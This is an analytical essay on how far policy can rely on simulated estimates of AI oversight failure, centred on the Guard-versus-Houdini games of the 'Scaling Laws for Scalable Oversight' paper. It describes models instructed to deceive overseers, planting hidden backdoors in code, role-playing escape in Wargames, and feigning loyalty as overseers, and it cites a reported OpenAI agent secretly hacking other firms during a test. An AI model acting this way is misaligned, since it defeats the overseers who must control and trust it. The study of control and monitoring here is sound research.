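# How much weight simulated estimates of AI oversight failure should carry in policy

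## What a simulated risk estimate is, and what can give it weight

People or other AI systems oversee an AI system by checking what it does and stepping in when it does something it should not. Oversight fails when they do not detect or stop conduct they were supposed to prevent. Nobody has a record of how often oversight will fail with systems more capable than their overseers, so some researchers estimate it by simulation. They have AI models play simplified games, with one model as the overseer and another as the system being overseen, and extrapolate from the wins and losses to larger gaps in ability.

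Suppose an adviser tells a minister that oversight succeeded about 10% of the time in one such simulation. The minister could fund more research, choose between two ways of supervising AI, write a limit into law, or refuse a licence to a company whose system seems to break that limit. The same figure might justify one of these decisions and be useless for another. Its weight depends a lot on where it came from and how wrong the underlying model could be about what matters for the decision.

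The games are stylized models, which deliberately keep a few features of a system and drop the rest, much as an underground map keeps the order of the stations and drops the distances. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a US National Research Council committee report on simulation in science and engineering, points out that a model with no omissions would be too complicated to work with. Leaving out most of what happens inside a real AI company is therefore an objection to a game only if something left out would change the answer.

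### Where a risk figure can come from

Some risk figures come from counting past events, as when an insurer estimates the chance of a burglary from the number of houses broken into last year. Others are calculated from established laws, as when an engineer works out the load at which a steel beam will bend. In a simulation, someone builds a model, runs it many times and counts what happens inside the model. Other figures come from expert judgement. Most published figures mix these methods, since a simulation usually takes some inputs from counts and others from judgement.

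The risk of the worst outcomes cannot be estimated by counting past events, because there are none. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* makes this point about global catastrophes in general. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, found no single best substitute for counting, though some methods suit particular purposes better than others. They drew on 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and complained that researchers often quote figures from poor applications of a method when better applications exist.

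The source of a figure also affects what it means. The National Research Council gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. If one in ten weapons is made defective, each has a 10% chance of failing, and about nine in ten will work. If instead the design relies on science that nobody can test, and experts think there is a 10% chance the science is wrong, each weapon still has a 10% chance of failing, but either all of them will fail or none will.

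The minister's 10% is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that oversight succeeds on one attempt in ten, in which case ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. It could also be somebody's confidence that the method works at all, in which case the chance is still 10% after ten attempts.

### When the form of the model is wrong

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, assuming the model's form is right. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, such as which variables it includes, how the equations connect them, and what it omits. Margins of error usually cover only parameter uncertainty, which can make them much too narrow.

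*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) describes a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, work would be proportional to effort. With friction, the true output at effort *x* is 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*), a curve that bends gently downward. An analyst who does not know about the bend takes 91 noisy measurements, at efforts between 0.1 and 4, and fits a straight line through zero. The estimated slope is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The line looks reasonable within the range of the data. At an effort of 4, it gives an output of 2.28, compared with a true value of 2.17.

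Extending the line to an effort of 6 gives an output of about 3.43, with an interval of two standard deviations either side running from 3.28 to 3.57. The true output is 3.0, well outside that interval. The interval reflects uncertainty about the line's slope, which was not the main problem.

Collecting more data in the same range makes this worse. The standard deviation of the slope was 0.029 with 11 measurements. With unlimited measurements it would shrink to zero, and the analyst would be certain of 3.39. O'Hagan finds that adding a term to the model for the gap between the line and reality works well for predictions inside the range of the data. Outside that range, the measurements carry no information about the gap, so the analyst needs other knowledge, such as that friction losses start at zero and grow with effort.

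That example is a toy, but the same pattern appears in larger tests. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) tests methods in which a language model proposes equations to fit data, using 109 problems with known correct answers. With a single best equation, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time inside the range of the data and about 63% of the time beyond it. Keeping 24 alternative equations and widening the interval wherever their predictions differed raised the figure beyond the range to about 93%, but did not make the predictions themselves more accurate. This is encouraging, but the method depends on the equations giving different predictions. If all of them omit the same thing, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

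A margin of error calculated from the games for the minister's figure would mostly reflect how many games the researchers played. Playing more of the same games will not settle the structural question of whether the same pattern holds for AI systems far more capable than the players.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Modellers check and adjust their models in three ways that are easy to confuse. Verification checks whether the computer code solves the model's equations correctly. Calibration tunes the inputs until the model's output matches data. Validation compares the model with observations that were not used to build it.

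The National Research Council illustrates all three with a bowling ball. Experimenters want to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. Their model includes only gravity, and they pretend to know only that its strength is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. For verification, they compare the program's fall times with the exact formula. For calibration, they time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and use the results to narrow down the strength of gravity. For validation, they drop the ball from 60 metres and find that the measured time agrees with the prediction.

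Even so, the committee considers confidence in the 100-metre prediction hard to quantify formally. The model ignores air friction, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would for a basketball. The experimenters know this from physics, not from their five calibration drops. The report's general rule is that validation gives direct information about accuracy only in the region the observations cover.

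The committee also limited itself to models based on physical laws, which often give a good basis for predicting beyond the data. A game between AI models has no such laws behind it. Verifying the code that scores the game and calibrating a curve to the scores do not validate the game against the oversight of real systems in use.

### True, or good enough for a purpose

The best-known attack on claims of validation, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), is older than any of these games. It concerns models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including the ones behind a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The paper argues that nobody can verify such models, using "verification" to mean a demonstration that a model is true, which is a stronger standard than a check on its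 code.

Proof is possible only in a closed system, where every component is fixed and known, as in mathematics. A groundwater model is open because it depends on the properties of rock across kilometres, which geologists measure in small samples at a few places, and on assumptions about chemistry that modellers cannot check everywhere. If the model's output disagrees with observation, something is wrong, though it may be hard to find out what. A match is in some ways less informative, because a different model could have produced the same output, or two errors could have cancelled out. Concluding from a match that the model is true is therefore a logical mistake. Similarly, if someone promises to stay home when it rains, finding them at home does not show that it is raining, because they may also stay home on sunny days.

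Oreskes and colleagues also noted that when reviewers re-examined five cases in which modellers had predicted the behaviour of groundwater, none of the predictions had been accurate. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they did not foresee. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can support a model only by degrees, and that the main value of models is heuristic, in helping people explore "what if" questions and see where to look next. They expected the same to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

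The logical half of this argument rules out certainty about any claim about the natural world, including weather forecasts, which people are right to use. So it cannot separate the models that deserve some trust from those that deserve none. The five failed predictions are more troubling for a policymaker, because they involve models that had fitted the past well.

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) responds directly to this argument and offers a more useful approach. She thinks that even talk of "confirming the model" is a mistake, since modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. They can instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. In her stricter sense, a model is adequate if people of a given kind, using it in a given way and in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. One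 of her examples is a storm surge model used at the US National Hurricane Center to predict whether the sea will pass set danger levels at particular places within 48 hours. If forecasters using the model nearly always predict this correctly, it is adequate for that purpose, whatever it misrepresents.

A model can be inadequate for one question and still be useful for another. The conference talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them for some other variables.

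Evidence of adequacy is direct when the evaluator can observe how the model performs at its intended task, as with storm surges. Often this is impossible or undesirable. Parker mentions a model of how radioactive material would spread from a breached reactor. Scientists can test it on other substances in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is weaker evidence of adequacy. This is the problem of external validity, the extent to which a result from a test setting holds outside it. Climate models raise a further difficulty because scientists run them under several paths of future emissions, at most one of which will happen. Each run is a conditional projection, a statement of what would follow if its assumptions held. Most of these runs describe counterfactuals, courses of events that will never happen, so nobody can compare them with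 the outcome.

When the evidence is too weak for one purpose, Parker suggests trying a less demanding one. Showing that something could happen takes less evidence than predicting that it will.

Parker's view has a weakness that Oreskes and colleagues had already noticed in an earlier version of the idea. Scientists working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. A model that is good enough for getting a licence may still be poor for keeping people safe, so it matters who chooses the purpose. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to raise a related worry that the test works less well when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. The minister is in the same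 position, using a figure from researchers who may have built their games to answer a different question.

Governments already accept that models need some testing. *Quality assuring analysis*, a guidance page for British government analysts, asks departments to verify and validate their work to make sure it is fit for purpose, even if it is a back-of-napkin sum. In a US case that Oreskes and colleagues cite, a federal appeals court found the government liable for making no effort to determine the reliability of a computer model behind emission limits for power plants. Neither the guidance nor the ruling settles how much testing is enough, which depends on how the model is used.

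### Four uses of a figure in policy

The least demanding use of a simulated estimate is to draw attention to a risk. The model only has to show that a failure could plausibly happen, by a route that exists in the real world as well as in the game. It hardly matters whether the success rate is 10% or 30%.

Ranking options requires more of a model. Its estimates can be wrong as long as the errors affect every option about equally, but the ranking goes wrong when the model omits something that matters more for one option than for another. Parker discusses a study of the Rhine delta in which researchers used a fast, coarse model to screen and rank water policies up to the end of the century. They could not test those predictions directly, so they checked, among other things, whether the model put lake levels on the right side of damage thresholds in past years and whether changes to the dikes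 reduced flood damage by believable amounts.

A figure can also help set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a duty or prohibition applies. The number itself goes into the rule, so values on the model's scale have to correspond to levels of harm. Lawmakers could avoid this requirement by defining the limit as a score on a named test, but they would then need evidence that the score rises and falls with the harm.

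Showing that a threshold is met is the most demanding use, because the total error, including any error in the form of the model, must be smaller than the distance to the limit. For example, suppose a regulation requires O'Hagan's machine to have an output of at least 3.2 at an effort of 6. The analyst's interval runs from 3.28 to 3.57, entirely above the limit, so an inspector who relies on the fitted line will pass the machine even though its actual output is 3.0.

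## How oversight games produce a success rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play oversight games and calculated how the overseer's chance of success changes as the model it oversees becomes more capable. They wanted a number because regulators already set numerical risk limits for other dangerous technologies. Their examples are US limits of one in 100,000 per hour on aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year on reactor core damage.

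"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calls the overseer the Guard and the model trying to thwart it the Houdini. It estimates that when the Houdini is 400 rating points more capable than the Guard, oversight succeeds between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. These percentages were calculated in several steps from a table of wins and losses, not observed in play.

### The four games

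In the party game Mafia, the Guards are five villagers and the Houdini is one Mafia player, whose identity the villagers do not know. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The Guards win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Houdini wins if only one villager is left. Engels and colleagues tried only this line-up, and they warn that more Mafia players, extra roles or villagers of mixed ability could change the results.

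In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and picks one. The judge is the Guard and wins by picking the correct answer. The debaters are both called Houdinis, even though one of them argues for the correct answer. The paper notes two limits. The game assumes that the debaters argue against each other, which advanced systems might not do, and models may argue better for some positions than others, whether or not those positions are true.

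In Backdoor Code, the Houdini receives a working program and must add a hidden fault. The Houdini wins if the altered program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input that the Houdini names, and gets past a Guard looking for hidden faults. The Houdini has up to five attempts to meet the first two conditions, and if they all fail, the Guard wins without inspecting anything. The faults in these games were simpler than real ones and often obvious to a human reader. Each program was also a single file, unlike real programs, which span many.

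Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building a very capable AI. One model, the Houdini, plays that AI and tries to escape, and another, the Guard, plays the system monitoring it. Each submits five actions a month for five months. A third model, the Narrator, decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues point out that acting out an escape is very different from escaping, and that a model with a creative plan might be unable to carry it out. In an earlier version of the paper, they added that escape rates in the game were high but that it was premature to draw any conclusions from them.

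The Narrator is a weak point because a stricter or more lenient one could presumably shift every result in the game at once. It was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and its output was repetitive in places, with the same fictional scientist appearing in 12% of the transcripts. Telling it to be strict reportedly made little difference to how results changed with ability, which is reassuring about that trend but less so about the success rates themselves.

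In all four games, the researchers instructed the Houdinis to be deceptive rather than training them to be, partly because many of the models belong to companies that do not let outsiders retrain them. The researchers think this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

### From wins to ratings

The researchers ran the games between February and April 2025 with 14 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The weakest was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and the strongest a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model played as Guard against every model as Houdini, which gives a 14-by-14 table. Each cell shows the share of games one Guard won against one Houdini.

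Some of those cells are noisy. In Wargames each pairing played 50 games, so if a Guard's true chance was 50%, its measured share would typically be off by about seven percentage points. (One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play Wargames at all.)

The next step boils the table down to Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which the difference between two ratings translates into an expected win rate. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

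1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning. A Houdini 200 points ahead leaves the Guard with about 24%, one 400 points ahead leaves about 9%, and one 800 points ahead leaves about 1%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies Houdini's odds of winning by ten. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess and have nothing to do with AI. A computer searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates best match the table.

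Each model gets two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Separate ratings are sensible because a model that is good at hiding something may not be good at finding it, and because one role may be easier than the other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the second problem in Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. Ordinary Elo ratings mixed up a model's skill with the built-in odds of the role it drew, so the paper used a method that rates each role separately.

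Even with two ratings, the formula predicts the outcome of every match from a single difference in ratings, so it can't account for a Guard that does unusually well against one particular Houdini. This kind of exception does occur in poker, which *Game Arena* also includes. GPT-5 mini had the worst overall results of ten models, losing about 95 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places above it.

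### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues need to know how skill at each game depends on general ability before they can use the ratings of 14 existing models to estimate how a stronger one would perform. They measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They call this measure imperfect because it may partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than how intelligent the model is.

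They then assume that the relationship has three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, so its rating sits on a flat plateau. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler does too. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line. At some higher level the rating flattens out again, because there is nothing left to learn: two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise. If the plateaus end and begin at general ratings *a* and *b*, and the lower plateau is at a game rating of *L*, then the game rating at general rating *g* is

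- *L*, when *g* is at or below *a*;
- *L* + *m*(*g* − *a*), when *g* is between *a* and *b*;
- *L* + *m*(*b* − *a*), when *g* is at or above *b*.

The slope *m* is how many points of game rating a model gains for each point of general rating. The paper treats the middle stretch as straight for simplicity, but acknowledges that it may not be.

The researchers tested this shape on Counting-to-21, a game with a known solution. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to make five. The researchers described the rules to various models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and set the programs against each other. Performance was low and roughly flat among weak models,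 rose among stronger ones, and levelled off among the best once they had discovered the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated from this pattern, which the researchers partly blame on the Chatbot Arena ratings.

This is a fair test of whether the shape can occur but a weak test of whether it holds for oversight, because a solved game is bound to have an upper plateau and nobody has solved oversight. It also doesn't show where the bends would fall in another game. For the four oversight games, the researchers chose between a straight line and a line with a plateau using a standard statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

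The fitted lines differ a lot from game to game. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, and Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved while Houdinis stayed roughly flat. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved steeply while Guards stayed nearly flat, although Guards started well ahead. Engels and colleagues therefore advise designers of oversight to look for set-ups where the overseer begins with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than its opponent does.

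In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked. Among working faults, those from stronger models were no harder for the Guards to spot. The steep line therefore mostly reflects competence at programming. Extending it upwards as a straight line leaves out the limit on that kind of gain, since a model cannot produce a working fault more than 100% of the time.

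The debate result is also a bit less reliable than the summary suggests. The rising line for judges comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related test on programming problems, in which the speeches stayed fixed and a larger model from the same family replaced the judge. The judge's score rose by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 with speeches from only one speaker, but moved by no more than 0.005 with speeches from two. The test covered one change of judge on one kind of task, so it hardly refutes a trend across 14 models, but it suggests that the trend depends on the material.

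A strong model judging a debate may pick the right answer because the debate exposed a mistake or because it already knew the answer. The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) separates these explanations by measuring each judge's accuracy before and after the debate. In that experiment, debate helped the human judges correct themselves but did not help the weaker AI judges. Engels and colleagues used only AI judges, and their win rates combine prior knowledge with whatever the debate added.

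### Nested oversight

A weak Guard will usually lose to a far stronger Houdini. One proposed remedy, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, is to go up in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to control.

The calculation splits the gap in general rating into equal steps. At each step, it takes the Guard's and the Houdini's game ratings from the fitted lines and puts the difference into the Elo formula to get the chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so it multiplies these chances together. It repeats this for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and keeps the number that gives the highest overall chance of success.

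More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Which effect wins depends on two gaps between the first Guard and the final Houdini: the gap in general rating, *D*, and the gap in rating at the game, *d*. If both roles gain one point of game rating per point of general rating, then with *n* steps the Houdini's lead at each step is

*d* − *D* + *D*/*n*.

Suppose both gaps are 400 points, so a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability would be evenly matched. With one step, the Houdini leads by 400 and the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With two steps, the Houdini leads by 200 each time. The Guard's chance at each step rises to about 24%, but it has to win both, so adding an intermediate overseer lowers its overall chance to 0.24 squared, or about 6%.

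The chance with two steps is 1 divided by (1 + √10)². The denominator expands to 1 + 2√10 + 10, or about 17.3, compared with 11 for a single step. The extra middle term is positive whatever the numbers, and more steps add more such terms. Engels and colleagues prove by calculus that one step is always best when the two gaps are equal.

Nesting can help when the game favours the Guard. Take an example from the paper, with the same slopes, a general gap of 500 points and a game gap of 300. A Guard now has a 200-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability, so small steps can put it ahead. The formula gives these chances of overall success:

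| Number of steps | Even game (both gaps 400) | Game favouring the Guard (general gap 500, game gap 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best in the second game, though the gain over one step is modest. Nesting helped much more in some of the plotted cases with wide gaps and a big advantage for the Guard, where it raised the chance of success from roughly 5% to roughly 95%. When the Guard's advantage is extreme, the best number of steps settles at about one for every 174 points of general gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points.

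According to the paper, unequal steps might do better than equal ones, so its success rates are a lower bound in that respect. This holds only if the rest of the model is right, including the multiplication.

Multiplying the rates assumes that each step's chance of success doesn't depend on how earlier steps went. Engels and colleagues played only single games, not chains, and they list this as a key limitation because dependence between steps could make errors build up or fade. Multiplying was far too pessimistic in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long sequences of software tasks, each relying on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed about 95% of the tasks when it did them singly, which would imply a 35% chance of getting through 20 in a row, but it got through 72.7% of the time. Part of the difference came from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate task, and the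 test covered software tasks rather than oversight.

For oversight, the error could go in either direction. The calculation assumes that a model that loses its game as Houdini then becomes a loyal Guard. But losing at Mafia does not make a model trustworthy, and none of the four games tests whether it would serve honestly as Guard.

### What the four success rates mean

Engels and colleagues got their final figures by putting each game's fitted lines into the nested calculation. They treated the lines as exact, set any slightly negative slope to zero, and assumed that no model ever reaches the upper plateau. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in the version presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives the rates below for a general gap of 400 points. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the score an overseer could get with no skill.

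| Game | Estimated oversight success | Success with a mindless rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 38% to 47%, if the daily vote is replaced by drawing lots |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50%, by tossing a coin |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 100%, by flagging every program |
| Wargames | 9.4% | No obvious rule, since the Narrator decides |

In the debate game, the judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing at random. Debate's 51.7% success rate is the highest of the four games but barely better than chance, so it would be a mistake to tell a minister that debate works five times as well as inspecting code.

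The Mafia figure is odd in the opposite way. With six players, eliminating a random player each day would catch the Mafia player in about 47% of games if play starts at night and about 38% if it starts by day. An estimate of 13.5% therefore implies that discussion leaves the villagers much worse off than choosing at random. That is possible, since a persuasive opponent can steer a vote. It is also what one would expect from a formula with no floor, which keeps lowering the Guard's chances as the gap grows, even when the Guard would do better by choosing at random.

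The stated win conditions in Backdoor Code don't penalize false alarms, so a Guard could win every game by calling every program suspicious. That strategy would be useless in a real company, which has to ship code. The researchers did instruct Guards to let legitimate code pass. But a win rate that ignores false alarms measures only half of an overseer's job, and the more cautious of two equally perceptive models will score better on it.

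The 14 models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. Even if the weakest were the first Guard, the final Houdini would have to be 126 points stronger than any model tested. Every rate in the table therefore relies on extending the fitted lines beyond the tested range, like the straight line in O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction.

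In Backdoor Code, the Guards' 10.0% success rate comes from extending a steep line beyond the data. In the games played, their success rate never fell far below 50%, even when the weakest Guards faced the strongest Houdinis. There is good reason to think the line would flatten, because it mostly reflects how often a Houdini's program works.

The decimal places suggest more precision than these rates have. An earlier version of the paper gave similar figures, 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, but that similarity is little evidence that the lines continue. The rates also have no margins of error, because the calculation treats the slopes and starting points as known.

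Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In the earlier version, they explicitly left open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world and said that an answer would require measuring the slopes for methods that developers actually plan to use. They consider their games relatively simple and think the most important next step is to apply the framework to more realistic ones. They think this step is needed before the result can serve as an estimate of the Compton constant, their name for the chance that powerful AI escapes human control.

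### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the four games on newer models, so the slopes are based on systems several generations old. Checking whether newer models fall on the lines fitted in 2025 would be a useful validation test. It would also take fairly little work, because the games and scoring code already exist.

The closest comparison is the Werewolf competition in *Game Arena*, which covers ten leading models as of February 2026 and about 31,500 games. Each game has eight players, including two werewolves and two villagers with special powers, so the competition varies some of the features that Engels and colleagues held fixed in Mafia. The best models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did well as both werewolves and villagers. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not fit game ratings against general ability, so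 their results cannot confirm or correct the slopes.

These results do bear on the assumption that general ability drives skill at a game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 won at poker by a clear margin but came fourth at chess, nearly 400 points behind the leader. The researchers conclude that a model's strength is not consistent across games. If so, one general rating will only loosely predict skill at a particular game, and may predict skill at overseeing a real system even less well.

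Other researchers have found the broad direction of the 2025 result easier to use than its percentages. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how various safety problems change as models grow, reports that oversight success falls as the capability gap widens. That trend depends much less on the details of the games than a figure of 10.0% does. It could still hold with a different Narrator, a different line-up in Mafia or a bend in one of the lines, as long as stronger opponents remain harder to oversee.

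## From game results to a probability of losing control

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who wrote the oversight paper with three of his students, publicly put the chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) likened his calculation to one that the physicist Arthur Compton supposedly made before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in building powerful AI. He wanted AI companies to calculate the Compton constant themselves, because "we feel good about it" was not enough. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

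The article does not show how the 90% was calculated. An obvious guess is that it comes from subtracting the paper's success rates from 100%. At a gap of 400 points, that gives failure rates of 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code, 90.6% for Wargames and 48.3% for Debate. Three of the four are close to 90%, but quoting only that figure leaves out the much lower rate for Debate.

The games measure whether an overseer loses, while the quoted claim is about a threat to human existence. PC Gamer then reported that advanced AI was 90% likely to be something that "could" pose a threat, which is weaker still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who give odds of AI "doom" mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so two people can quote the same percentage for different outcomes.

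Engels and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They say the framework can estimate the Compton constant only after it is tested in more realistic settings, such as the methods developers use to train models on human feedback. By that standard, the four games do not yet give a value for the constant. Any estimate would be one minus the overseer's chance of winning.

The 400-point gap is also an assumption, not a forecast of how far a superintelligence would be ahead of its overseers. Applying the game results to superintelligence requires choosing a gap, but the games provide no evidence about which gap to choose, and the Elo formula gives very different answers for different gaps.

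### What a 400-point gap measures

On Chatbot Arena, the website that supplies the general ratings, a 400-point gap means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The ratings are a reasonable measure of ability as long as voters can tell which answer is better. For example, if two models are both much better than the voters at checking a proof, the votes will presumably depend more on tone and layout.

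Ratings might then bunch together at the top. A system could be far ahead of its overseer at deception and only 50 points ahead on the website, or the other way round. The published margins of error on the 14 ratings are at most eight points either way, but they cover only noise in the votes, not the possibility that votes stop tracking ability.

### How far the answer moves

The fitted lines affect the result mainly through the Houdini's lead at the game, rather than its lead in general ability. The table below keeps the gap in general rating at 400 points and assumes that both roles gain one point of game rating per point of general rating. It uses the paper's formula with the best number of steps for each case.

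| Houdini's lead at the game | Best number of steps | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 300 points | 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 200 points | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 points | 2 | 41% | 59% |
| 0 points | 2 | 58% | 42% |

The AI is equally capable in every row, and only the game changes, from one that favours neither side to one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

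Some of that advantage comes from rules that the researchers chose. In Backdoor Code, they took a majority vote of five separate judgements by the Guard, and they removed all comments from the program before the Guard saw it. A real company could use fifty judgements, or let the overseer watch the program being written. The figure therefore reflects the oversight arrangement at least as much as it reflects AI, which is a good reason for a company to calculate it for its own arrangement instead of quoting one value for AI in general.

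A small error in a slope has a similar effect. Suppose the Houdini gains 0.75 points of skill per point of general rating instead of 1. Over 400 points, its lead shrinks from 400 to 300, and the chance that oversight succeeds with one step rises from 9% to 15%. If its skill stops improving halfway, the lead is 200 points and the chance is 24%. The line could also underestimate the Houdini's skill, because a much stronger model might discover a trick that none of the 14 tested models could find.

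### Whether the steps stand or fall together

In the last row of the table, the overseer has a 76% chance of succeeding at each of two steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at both is the product, 58%. If the same circumstances decide both steps, so that they always succeed or fail together, the overall chance is 76%. If the two failures never coincide, it is 52%.

Adding steps widens the range of possible overall probabilities. When ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% if the steps are independent, 95% if they all succeed or fail together, and 50% if no two steps fail together.

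Shared failures improve the result because every step in nested oversight has to work. If two steps fail, it is better for both to be in the same chain, which leaves other chains intact. Safety engineers usually worry about shared failures, but that is because a plant with several barriers is safe as long as one holds, and a shared weakness can defeat them all at once.

Dependence could add failures as well as rearrange them. If half of the models that lose the first game only pretend to be loyal overseers and then let the next model through, the 58% falls to 29%.

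### Actors and a judge

Every Houdini tries to beat its overseer because the researchers tell it to. The games therefore estimate the chance that oversight fails *if* the AI tries to get past it. A probability of losing control also needs the chance that the AI tries. If that chance were 10%, a 90% failure rate in the games would become a 9% probability of losing control in this way. (Control might still slip away by other routes, such as people handing over decisions voluntarily.)

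Engels and colleagues do not estimate this missing factor. It is arguably close to 100%, since a powerful system in use for years would have many opportunities and need only try once. Zero is hard to defend, because Democracy Now! reported in July 2026 that an experimental OpenAI agent had secretly hacked into several other companies' infrastructure during what was meant to be a controlled test. But we cannot infer from one incident how often systems would try, which probably depends a lot on how developers train them. The 90% figure leaves the factor out, which amounts to setting it at 100%.

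In Wargames, a language model called the Narrator also decides whether the attempt worked. Suppose the overseer would actually contain the AI in half of all games, but the Narrator wrongly scores one in five of those as an escape. The overseer's measured success rate would then be 40%, a drop of about 70 rating points. Running more games would not reveal the error, because the same bias would apply to them too.

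There is some reason to suspect an error of this kind. Engels and colleagues traced a recurring fictional scientist in the transcripts to what seems to be a character on an AI chat site. A Narrator that takes characters from existing fiction may also take plots from it, and stories about an AI trying to escape would be dull if the AI usually failed. This is speculation, but having people judge a sample of the games would test it.

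### If one failure were permanent

The Compton constant covers a single run of nested oversight. The paper also considers what happens if a developer repeats the run at regular intervals of length *τ*, perhaps once for each new model, and the first failure ends human control permanently. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each run. The chance of still having control after one run is 1 − *p*, and after a time *t* it is

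(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives what the paper calls the control half-life:

half-life = *τ* × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*).

| Chance of failure per run | Control half-life |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 69 intervals |
| 10% | about 6.6 intervals |
| 90% | about 0.3 intervals |

With one run a year, these are about 69 years, six and a half years and a little under four months. The last figure means that control would most likely end at the first run. It isn't a literal time, since nothing can fail between runs.

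Under the formula, doubling the time between runs doubles the half-life, whatever the value of *p*. A government that did not know how to make oversight more reliable could therefore still gain time by making risky runs less frequent, provided that the longer interval did not also make each run riskier, for example by allowing a bigger jump in ability between models.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of losing control. If *p* is 10%, the probability of keeping control through ten runs is about 35%. But the 10% might instead be the probability that the whole method of oversight is unsound, like the untested design in the National Research Council's weapons stockpile example. In that case, the probability of keeping control is 90% over ten runs or a thousand, and there is no half-life because it never falls to one half.

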